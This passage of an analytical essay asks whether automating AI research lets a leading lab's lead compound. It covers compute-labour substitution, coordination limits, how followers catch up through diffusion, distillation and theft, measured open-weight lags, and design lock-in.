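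The two-lab calculation already assumes that nothing leaks, so perfect secrecy only holds the lag constant. In practice followers learn a good deal from leaders, and a follower that has kept up by using the leader's ideas would fall back to its own speed once it lost them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models three closed labs that exchange very little, where only the leading lab's internal loop is strong enough to sustain itself, and only just. The labs' capabilities gradually diverge because the leader starts with a stronger loop, and secrecy keeps the others from benefiting from it. Automated labs may also find secrets easier to keep. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that AI researchers presumably won't be tempted to quit and found a competitor.

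Withholding models would have a similar effect. While the leader sells its best models, a follower can use them for its own research, so the follower's effort depends partly on the leader's A. If the leader keeps them for itself, the follower has only its own models. But the leader then gives up revenue it would have spent on more chips.

### Labour without chips

So far the loop has treated research effort as something that grows whenever AI labour does. Experiments need compute too, and if the AI researchers are all waiting for chips, adding more of them achieves little. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. With K for research compute and L for labour,

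R = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The weight γ is the relative importance of compute, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements, like drivers and taxis, when it is below 1.

With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes R = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L), so one unit each of compute (K) and labour (L) gives an output of 1. If labour increases a hundredfold and compute stays fixed, output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. It could never exceed 2, however much labour was added. With an elasticity of 1, the same hundredfold increase would raise output to 10, and with an elasticity of 2, to about 30.

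In the low-elasticity case, a lab with 100 times today's AI labour produces only 9% more research than a lab with 10 times today's labour and the same chips (1.98 versus 1.82 times today's output). Doubling the first lab's chips would nearly double its output. If AI research works this way, the lab with the most compute will lead, and better AI researchers will help mainly by earning the money to buy more compute.

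Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case means for the loop. If the elasticity is above 1, the old condition, r above 1, is enough for growth to explode. If it is exactly 1, only labour's share of the gain feeds back, so with equal weights r would have to exceed 2. Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes a discount of this kind, because its simulations assume an elasticity of exactly 1. If the elasticity is below 1, growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion unaided.

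Whitfill and Wu also estimated the elasticity, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As chips got cheaper relative to researchers' pay, labs bought more chips per researcher, and the strength of that response shows how well one replaces the other. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are good substitutes. They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could afford. Frontier models have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive even though chips have become cheaper. With this measure, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

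The answer depends on whether AI researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data can't settle this, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that both results could be wrong if it changed a lot.

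Forethought's reasons for optimism are about small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and plentiful AI labour could catch bugs before a run, stop failing runs early and pick experiments more carefully. But AI researchers use chips too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. At some point, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas.

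### How many researchers can work at once

Even a lab with unlimited chips could run out of ways to use its researchers. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least make twice as much of everything, but a lab gains nothing if its extra researchers write the same paper again. Trammell argues that the standard growth models are wrong to imply that a lab with enough researchers can make progress as fast as it likes, even though they allow for some duplicated effort through λ. In a robot factory, for example, no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually in several rounds.

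Research on AI has a similar minimum duration. Part of each training run consists of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, and adding chips allows more runs side by side without shortening any of them. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and combine them. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever makes this possible, such as the agent teams Anthropic has developed, and proposes that useful research effort is limited by the scarcer of two things, the researchers themselves or the means of coordinating them. There are then three cases:

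1. Coordination improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The usual result holds, and an r above 1 brings an explosion.
2. Coordination improves faster than the technology as a whole but more slowly than research effort. The explosion still comes, later.
3. Coordination improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automating research may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

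An r above 1 is therefore necessary in Trammell's model but no longer sufficient. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records without months of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But identical copies tend to share blind spots, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than two people who disagree.

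In the third case, a leader's extra AI researchers add little to its lead. Suppose one lab can run a million of them and its rival 100,000, but nobody knows how to use more than 50,000 productively. Both labs then progress at the same speed, and the leader keeps the lead it started with. Better coordination tools would help it more than additional researchers would. Hyperdimensional raises a related doubt. Amodei has said that labs' human researchers already improve efficiency roughly fourfold a year, much of it through small gains. If those researchers were already finding most of the available gains, automated ones might only double the yearly gain, or raise it by as little as 20%. At the extreme, they would find only the gains that people would have found anyway, though much faster.

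Generation time, Ord's term for how long an improved system takes to help produce the next one, also limits the loop. He shows that growth can't reach infinity by a particular date unless the generation time falls towards zero, although growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time. If a generation takes three months, a rival three months behind is one generation behind, and the gap is whatever one generation adds. That could be a lot, but the gap only widens if each generation adds more than the last.

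Nobody knows which of Trammell's cases applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show how many researchers a lab could put to use.

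## How quickly can followers catch up?

Two isolated labs with the same growth law stay the same number of months apart, however fast they progress. But a real follower can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its models' outputs, rent those models to do research, or steal the models. How far a lead can compound depends on how much of the leader's progress reaches followers in these ways, and how soon.

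### How progress leaks

Ideas spread most easily, because a follower can gain a lot just from learning that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab succeeds at something, the others believe it is possible and put real effort into it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in late 2024, several labs followed within months, some using several times less training compute.

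Even a follower that fully understood a new method on the day it came out would still have to train a model with it, and if the run takes three months, the leader gets three more months. Followers also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy the leaders.

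Researchers who change labs bring unpublished details with them, such as which promising experiments failed. But they move in both directions, and the leaders pay more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Rich labs can also read open labs' papers and take apart their models. Epoch therefore doubts that copied ideas and poached staff favour followers enough to make up for the roughly tenfold gap in compute that many of them face. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

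Distillation is more one-sided, because followers have more to learn from the leader's model than the leader has from theirs. Strictly speaking, it means learning from the probabilities the teacher model gives to every possible next token, which customers usually can't see. Rivals instead train on the text of its answers, or use the stronger model to judge their own model's answers. They don't need much text. Four billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Claude.

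How much this transfers depends on the skill and the size of the student. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, a student of almost the same active size kept nearly all of R1's ability on MATH, a set of competition problems (94.3% against 97.3%), but less on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (62.1% against 71.5%). The smallest student still scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would score about 25%. From several such comparisons, Epoch guesses that distillation lets followers use several times less compute across a broad range of skills, though probably not ten times less. Distillation also doesn't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by its own trial and error.

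A follower that buys access to the leader's model can also use it for its own research. The leader can cut off this access, but no one can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. Some open-weight models are now useful for research. scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, a test of writing the low-level programs that make experiments run efficiently on graphics chips. Easier porting of software between chips also helps followers, since it lets them use whatever chips they can get.

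Theft is the only way to wipe out a lead overnight. A thief who gets the weights has the model without doing the months of research and training behind it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) reduces the value of a lead by the chance of theft. If a rival has a one-in-three chance of stealing the weights, a six-month lead is worth only about four months on average. The report also considers whether merging Western labs into one project would make theft less likely. A merged project would leave fewer security systems to break into but would be a much more valuable target, and Forethought could not say which effect would be larger.

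### A model of a leader and a follower

Gan puts all of these channels into one number. The follower's progress each month is its own research plus a fixed fraction, δ, of its distance from the leader:

follower's progress = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research and G is the capability gap. If the leader advances at speed ν, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = ν − a − δG

When the gap is small there is little to copy, so a faster leader pulls away. As the gap grows, the follower has more to copy and speeds up. The two forces balance when dG/dt is zero, which gives the resting gap:

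G* = (ν − a)/δ

Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month on some scale, the follower gains 0.5 from its own research, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 15 points, because at that distance the follower copies 1.5 points a month, which equals the difference between the two labs' own speeds. If automated research doubles the leader's speed to 4 and doesn't change the follower's, the gap settles at 35 points.

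The time lag hardly changes. A gap of 15 points is 7.5 months of progress for a leader gaining 2 a month, and 35 points is 8.75 months for one gaining 4. Dividing the resting gap by the leader's speed gives a steady lag of (1 − a/ν)/δ, which is always less than 1/δ, or ten months in this example. So if diffusion works like this, a leader can widen the capability gap without limit by going faster, but it can't put a follower at the resting gap more than 1/δ behind in time. To raise that limit, it has to slow the copying. If the follower rents the leader's models and its own research speeds up by the same factor as the leader's, the gap only doubles, to 30, and the lag stays at 7.5 months.

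Gan's numbers come from an example scenario by the AI Futures Project, which judged that the follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that stops completely. Gan solved for the values that fit these judgements, which are a δ of 10.6% a month and a follower whose own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. The share of early progress that the follower owes to diffusion, 81%, follows from the two assumed times and is quite sensitive to them. In a simpler version with constant speeds, the share is 94% if the starting lag is four months instead of six, and 58% if it is eight.

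The follower needs twice as long as its lag to catch up with a halted leader because most of its progress has come from copying, and there is less left to copy as it gets closer. It has to make the remaining progress through its own slow research. Gan estimates that a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything, which is less than the six months it started behind, because its compute keeps growing. Compute growth also makes a frozen gap easier to close. If both sides pause and the follower secretly restarts a year later, it needs 8.6 months instead of 12.

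Diffusion can help a follower catch up with the leader but not pass it, because a lab has nothing to copy from one it has overtaken. In this calibration, a leader that cut its research from half of its compute to just under 1% would never be overtaken. That result depends on the assumption that the follower does so little research of its own, and it would not hold against a rival of similar size.

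The model also fits less well when the leader accelerates. At the start of Gan's scenario, the resting gap is about 0.10 on a capability scale from 0 to 1, and the actual gap is 0.06. Fifteen months later, the leader is halfway up the scale and moving about 7.5 times as fast, and the resting gap is about 0.8. The follower never settles at that gap, because diffusion at 10.6% a month takes about six and a half months to cover half the distance to it, and the leader finishes the scale in three more months. The actual gap widens until the end.

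The weakest part of the model is probably the constant δ, which implies that a follower twice as far behind copies twice as much each month. This seems doubtful, because much smaller students lose a lot of the teacher's ability in distillation, and some improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If followers can only copy ideas that work in models they can afford to train, δ would fall as the gap widened, and the gap might never settle at a stable size.

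### Could a rival use the leader's own model?

Parker Whitfill, one of the two economists who estimated how well labour replaces compute, has made a stronger case for followers. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The rival would be ahead, and would have spent far less on research because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. If automation makes each model the main input to the next one, a lab that sells its best model gives rivals the means to overtake it.

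The argument is right about costs but leaves out timing. OpenAI also has GPT-8, and had it before any customer did. Whether the rival overtakes OpenAI depends on how long that head start is and on who has more chips to train GPT-9. If they have equal chips and there is any delay before release, the rival stays behind, although following costs it little.

The usual reply is that the leader will keep its best models to itself, and there is already some evidence of this. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, or some version of it, from 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched the model through Project Glasswing six weeks later, on 7 April. A comparable public model, Fable 5, came out on 9 June, fifteen weeks after internal use began. It scores 160 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, against an estimated 161 for Mythos Preview. If a new generation takes three months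 to train, a leader with a fifteen-week head start could finish training GPT-9 before its rival could begin.

A leader could also sell the model but restrict what customers do with it. OpenAI already hides the full written reasoning of its models, which makes it harder to train other models on their output. A ban on research use would be harder to enforce, because a competitor's training code looks much like anyone else's code. Limiting volume might work better. A rival who wants the equivalent of a hundred thousand researchers would have to buy so much computing that the seller would notice, and the seller might prefer to use that computing itself. The leader could also release weaker general models, strong but narrow ones, or only the products its AI systems make.

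Withholding a model is harder if the leader has close competitors. The leader gives up revenue, and a rival's researchers can use the next-best lab's model instead, so the policy works only if every lab near the front follows it. Those researchers can also download an open-weight model that is a few months old. The leader's advantage is then whatever its private model can do that the open one can't, which could be a lot during an intelligence explosion but is probably modest now.

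Withholding a model from sale delays followers, but it also makes the model more worth stealing, and theft avoids the delay. The thief still needs chips to run it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If progress rises with research effort to the power 0.6, as in the median case of Forethought's simulations, a country with seven times the chips and the same software progresses a little over three times as fast. A Chinese lab with stolen weights would start level and then fall behind again, unless it could keep stealing. The ratio is between countries, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between any two labs.

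### How large the gaps are now

Open-weight followers are the easiest for outsiders to measure, because anyone can test them. The usual method is to find when a closed model, one available only through its maker's service, first matched an open model's score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, did this for models since 2024. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because it puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI made the same comparison on its own capabilities index in October 2025 and May 2026. scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag on two indexes, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's time horizons. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking skills.

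| Date | Follower | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best open-weight models | Epoch AI, capabilities index | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Epoch AI, capabilities index | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (China) | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (China) | scaling01, Epoch's capabilities index | 4.4–5.3 months |
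| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Mozilla, METR's time horizons | about 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | Barry, cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Raschka, Progress Index | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | Raschka, Progress Index | 177 days |

The two July figures are for the same model, so the choice of test can change the answer threefold. scaling01 points out that 58% of the Artificial Analysis index comes from agentic tasks and fairly short coding problems. Epoch's index instead estimates how difficult each benchmark is and infers the one underlying ability that best explains all of a model's scores. Kimi K3 was strong on coding but still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. None of the 35 benchmark results Moonshot published for the model covered cyber skills,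 long documents or serious mathematics.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, which Axios took as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But those benchmarks didn't test the cyber capabilities Amodei meant. Barry's October measurement of six to seven months is at the short end of Amodei's range. A lag of that size doesn't protect against software attacks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

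The lag also depends on the day it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something new. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. A figure taken just after a follower's launch therefore makes the follower look closer than it usually is.

Raschka's data also show that a follower's capability gap can grow while its time lag stays the same. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind with 337 points, and Amazon Ergo was six months behind with 323. Closed models had therefore gained 31 points in the latest three months, compared with 14 in the three months before. The gap for a follower that stayed three months behind would have more than doubled.

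These lags are all backward-looking. For a compounding lead, the length of time the leader has a capability to itself matters more, and that can only be known afterwards. In July scaling01 extended the trends on Epoch's index and estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after its launch, or in late December 2026 if Moonshot kept to its own faster trend. Moonshot may have matched it sooner, seven months after the launch and more than eight after Anthropic's staff first used the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is on a par with Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and Fable 5.1 scores 166 on Epoch's, above the estimate for Mythos Preview. This inference combines two indexes, and the Artificial Analysis one rated Kimi K3 much more favourably, so a direct test might not confirm it.

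The lags are shorter among the leading labs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of September, so Google reached that score at most seven or eight weeks after Anthropic. It was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. At least on public models, none of these labs has held a lead that a rival would call insurmountable.

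These figures leave out unreleased models. Mythos Preview suggests that the hidden part of the lag can be as long as the visible part. scaling01 suspects that some of the apparent catch-up in July came from American labs holding back their strongest models while the law on releasing models with dangerous cyber and weapons skills was unclear. More thorough safety testing might add another month. If so, a follower three months behind the public frontier could easily be six months behind the private one.

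### Has automation widened them?

Automation of AI research rose quickly in 2026, most clearly at Anthropic between February and August. If a lead were already compounding, some sign of it should appear over the same months.

The frontier seems to have sped up. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year. That pace held in the spring, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about five points more than its GPT-5.2 Pro had four and a half months earlier. From there to Fable 5.2, the record rose by nearly 15 points in six and a half months, or about 26 a year. But the true rise could have been much smaller, because Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 156 to 167. One unusually good model also accounts for a lot of the rise.

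The lag in months shows no clear trend. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 and Amazon Ergo was 175. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI described the lag's change from three months to four as a slight widening. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, with an average of seven, which would put Kimi K3 near the short end.

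Mozilla's figures suggest that open models are catching up. The task length they can handle doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Open models lag by 4.4 months, or 0.8 of a doubling, and at those rates would catch up in about eleven months. But METR had found that the task length the best models can handle doubled about every four months, which would mean the two groups are improving at almost the same speed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, give a more general reason to distrust such extrapolations: every benchmark reflects the era in which it was designed, so comparing gaps across years with one fixed set of tests is misleading.

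One would expect a faster frontier with a roughly constant lag if leaders and followers had both sped up, but also if automation had done very little and the labs had simply bought more chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Mythos Preview was rumoured to have ten trillion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, so size alone could explain part of the jump.

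Followers also use coding agents, including the leaders' own, so there is no unautomated lab to compare the leaders with. Distillation may have picked up at about the same time as automation. scaling01 noticed that from August to October 2025 the leading Chinese labs began improving faster than American labs on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute, and offered distillation as one possible explanation. Others included training towards well-known benchmarks, the relative ease of catching up, and luck, since the comparison picked out the two Chinese labs that had grown fastest. If automation lengthened the lag while distillation shortened it, the measured lag could stay flat even though both had an effect.

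The group of followers also keeps changing, because labs decide for commercial and political reasons whether to publish their weights. Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases, Baidu moved the other way after DeepSeek-R1, and Meta has gone back and forth. When a strong lab stops publishing its weights, the open-weight lag grows even though no lab has fallen behind.

Comparing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be fairer, since all three have large amounts of compute and similar access to agents. If automation were compounding at one lab, its lead over the other two should grow with each release, and should appear in its internal models before its public ones. But the labs don't publish when they first use each model, and each has made only a few public releases since Claude began leading a substantial part of Anthropic's research.

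## Why might a leading lab keep its early design choices?

People who expect lock-in think a leading lab will keep its early designs, even though it could rebuild its models from scratch every year, because by the time it is ahead those designs will be too costly to abandon. Economists trace much of this persistence to increasing returns, which occur when a technology gets better as more people use it, since users find its faults, suppliers improve its parts and workers learn the skills it needs.

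### How an early advantage can fix a choice

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, worked out what increasing returns do to a choice between two new technologies, and an article of 1989 made the model famous. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them (type R) prefer technology A and half (type S) prefer B, but every earlier buyer of a technology also makes it more attractive. In the notation of *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an S buyer gets a_S + s·n_A from A and b_S + s·n_B from B. Here a_S and b_S are the buyer's own valuations, n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already bought each technology, and s is what each earlier buyer adds. The S buyer abandons B as soon as

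n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

From then on both types buy A, each purchase adds to A's lead, and B never sells again.

If a buyer's own preference is worth 5 points and each earlier buyer adds 2, the threshold is a lead of 2.5 buyers, so a technology wins for good once it is three buyers ahead. There is a one-in-eight chance that the first three buyers are all type R, which settles the contest after three purchases. Otherwise the lead goes up and down like a run of coin tosses until one side is three ahead. When A leads by x buyers, its chance of winning is (x + 3)/6, which is one-half at the start, two-thirds when it leads by one and five-sixths when it leads by two.

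An early design can become dominant without being better. Arthur's example is the car. Between 1896 and 1898, one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day, and manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol and built it in volume. Steam never caught up, although a NASA study concluded in 1970 that a steam engine for cars could weigh about the same as a petrol one and cost no more to fuel. Nobody had built that engine in quantity, so the study was comparing an estimate with a real technology.

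Arthur's buyers each choose once and ignore the effect on later buyers, whereas a lab chooses repeatedly and can plan ahead. For example, a lab might have two possible designs, each of which improves with use as the lab builds up tools and knowledge. Design A yields 10 units of improvement from its first research project and one more unit with each project after that. Design B yields only 8 at first but gains three units with each project. A lab that looks one project ahead picks A (10 against 8), picks it again (11 against 8), and never tries B. After 20 projects, A yields 30 and B would still yield 8. If the lab switched then, B would yield less than A would have for eleven projects, match it on the twelfth, and make up the total loss by the 23rd.

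In this example the lab always needs three more projects on the new design than it has already done on the old one, so every project on the old design makes leaving it harder. But the same arithmetic is a reason to expect less lock-in when AI speeds up research. A lab that has done ten projects a year for ten years needs a little over ten more years to recover from a switch. A lab whose output doubles every year does slightly more work next year than in its whole history, so it recovers in about a year. Real gains from refining a design also taper off, and a lab would have good reason to switch once more work on the old design stops improving it. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market once learning has stopped improving them.

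### The hardware lottery

Chips and software add to these returns from outside the lab. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), which is most of what a neural network does. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be very good at it. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind write in a post for SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, that in 2012 Google's DistBelief system needed tens of thousands of processor cores for training, while AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular, needed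 two graphics chips.

Chip makers then began building hardware specifically for matrix multiplication. Google designed its TPU chip together with its machine-learning software, and Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, credits the chip with a 30-fold to 80-fold gain in operations per watt on neural networks. An idea that can't use such chips has to be far better in theory to look equal in practice. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an alternative image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and TPUs.

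Concentrating on one platform also has benefits. If everyone improves the same kind of chip and the same software, each gain helps everyone, and new ideas compete on more equal terms. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that the methods that make the best use of more computing power win in the long run, and by that standard deep learning won fairly. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg reply that nobody notices what a monoculture has missed until it stalls. This is hard to test, because there are few results from ideas that never got a fair trial. The benefits of the shared platform probably matter more to a lab deciding what to do next quarter, since they arrive now and a better kind of model might take ten years.

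Yazdanbakhsh estimates that developing a new chip takes two to three years, while algorithms often change within weeks or months. A lab that has bought chips suited to its current kind of model therefore has a reason to keep that kind of model while the chips last. Automation might weaken the hardware lottery, because AI tools could search for chips and algorithms that work well together, as the SIGARCH post suggests.

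### What builds up around a design

Much the same happens inside a lab when a team wants to replace full attention, in which the model can consult every earlier token, with a method that keeps a compressed summary of those tokens. The lab's kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on each chip, were written for the old method. Its scaling recipe, the rules for choosing model size, data and training settings as compute grows, came from many small runs of the old design. The data pipeline may supply too few of the long documents that the new method most needs to train on, and the evaluations may not measure what the summary loses. Customers have built products around the old model's behaviour, and the chips in the data centres have a balance of memory and speed that suits the old design. The lab can fix all of this, but the new design has to compete with the old one before most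 of that work is done.

MiniMax's earlier models mixed full attention with a kind that needs less compute, but its M2 model went back to full attention throughout. MiniMax (2025) explained that the more efficient kind could not yet "definitively beat full attention" in a production system. LMSYS (2025), a group that builds software for running models, concluded in a post on the case that more efficient methods succeed only when evaluation, data and infrastructure mature together.

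MiniMax kept its old design partly because of switching costs and partly because the design was better. It had tested many hybrids, and at larger scale they were much worse at connecting clues from different parts of a long document, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. But *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that MiniMax-M3, released in June 2026, uses a new sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. In sparse attention, each token draws on only selected parts of the earlier text. By then MiniMax had changed direction twice, the second time after about eight months.

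### What has lasted since 2017

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. It is a stack of similar blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka notes that DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 are still structurally similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. But many of the parts have changed.

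| Part | GPT-2 (2019) | Top open-weight models (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall structure | A stack of blocks with attention and feed-forward layers | The same |
| Attention | Every layer can consult every earlier token | Usually a mixture of methods, most of them cheaper |
| Feed-forward layer | One network for all tokens | Usually many "experts", of which each token uses a few |
| Residual connection | One stream | Several parallel streams in DeepSeek V4 |
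| Training | Pretraining on text | Pretraining, then reinforcement learning |

Attention has changed a great deal, but the central mechanism of the 2017 design, looking up individual earlier tokens, has survived. With full attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the comparisons a model makes to read it, and the model's memory use grows with every token it writes. Tan and colleagues classified 58 releases whose designs are public. None of the six from 2022 and 2023 combined different kinds of attention, but nine of 25 did in 2024–2025 and 17 of 27 in 2026 up to late September. In Kimi K3, three of every four attention layers fold the earlier text into a compact running state. But all eleven top open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compared in September could still look up individual earlier tokens.

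Reinforcement learning probably caused much of this change. It did not itself require a new architecture, but it produced reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Raschka explains in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that these chains, together with the long records agents keep of their work, have made memory and attention the main constraints. So one new training method helped push labs to redesign attention within about two years.

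Even the residual connection has started to change. On 31 December 2025, DeepSeek published a version with several parallel streams, which added 6.7% to training time in tests on an experimental model with 27 billion parameters. By May 2026, the company was using it in its flagship model, DeepSeek V4.

Mixture of experts took much longer to spread. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces it to 1991, when Jacobs and colleagues proposed a "gate" that weighs the outputs of several specialised networks. Every network still ran on every input, so adding experts added computation. Shazeer and colleagues later changed the gate so that only a few experts ran. Google's GShard then spread the experts over 2,048 chips, which required sending tokens between chips and back at each mixture-of-experts layer. With its open-weight Mixtral, the French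 developer Mistral showed that people outside the largest labs could adapt and run such a model. Kimi K2, released in 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32.6 billion of them for each token. Ten of the eleven models in Tan and colleagues' comparison are mixtures of experts. The design was of little use to builders of large models until someone had written the software to run it across thousands of chips, which is roughly what one would expect from the hardware lottery.

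In most of these cases, labs swapped one part for another that fits in the same place. An attention layer takes in one list of numbers per token and returns one list per token, so a lab can change how it works inside without changing the neighbouring layers. The lab can also make the change when it is about to train a new base model anyway. All eleven models still use a stack of layers.

This evidence comes only from developers that publish their designs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the architectures of their best models. Most of the evidence therefore concerns followers, who tend to have fewer chips and so more reason to look for attention methods that need less compute. The leaders may have changed their designs just as much, or much less.

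### Would AI researchers add entrenchment of their own?

AI agents learn about research mostly from published work, which covers transformers far more than anything that might replace them. The agents therefore probably write transformer code more fluently than code for other architectures, and propose changes that resemble existing ones. Several experiments from 2026 compared AI-generated research ideas with human ones, and in most of them the AI ideas were less varied.

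*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reconstructed the work that led up to real papers, asked models for an idea at that point, and compared it with the idea in the paper. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range and leaned heavily towards combining and synthesising existing work. This held across model families and scientific fields. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measured how widely ideas spread within one research area, and found a score of 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, a gap of 7.5%. The spread between ideas from different models was 0.570, which closes only about a third of the gap, so rival labs' agents may miss many of the same ideas.

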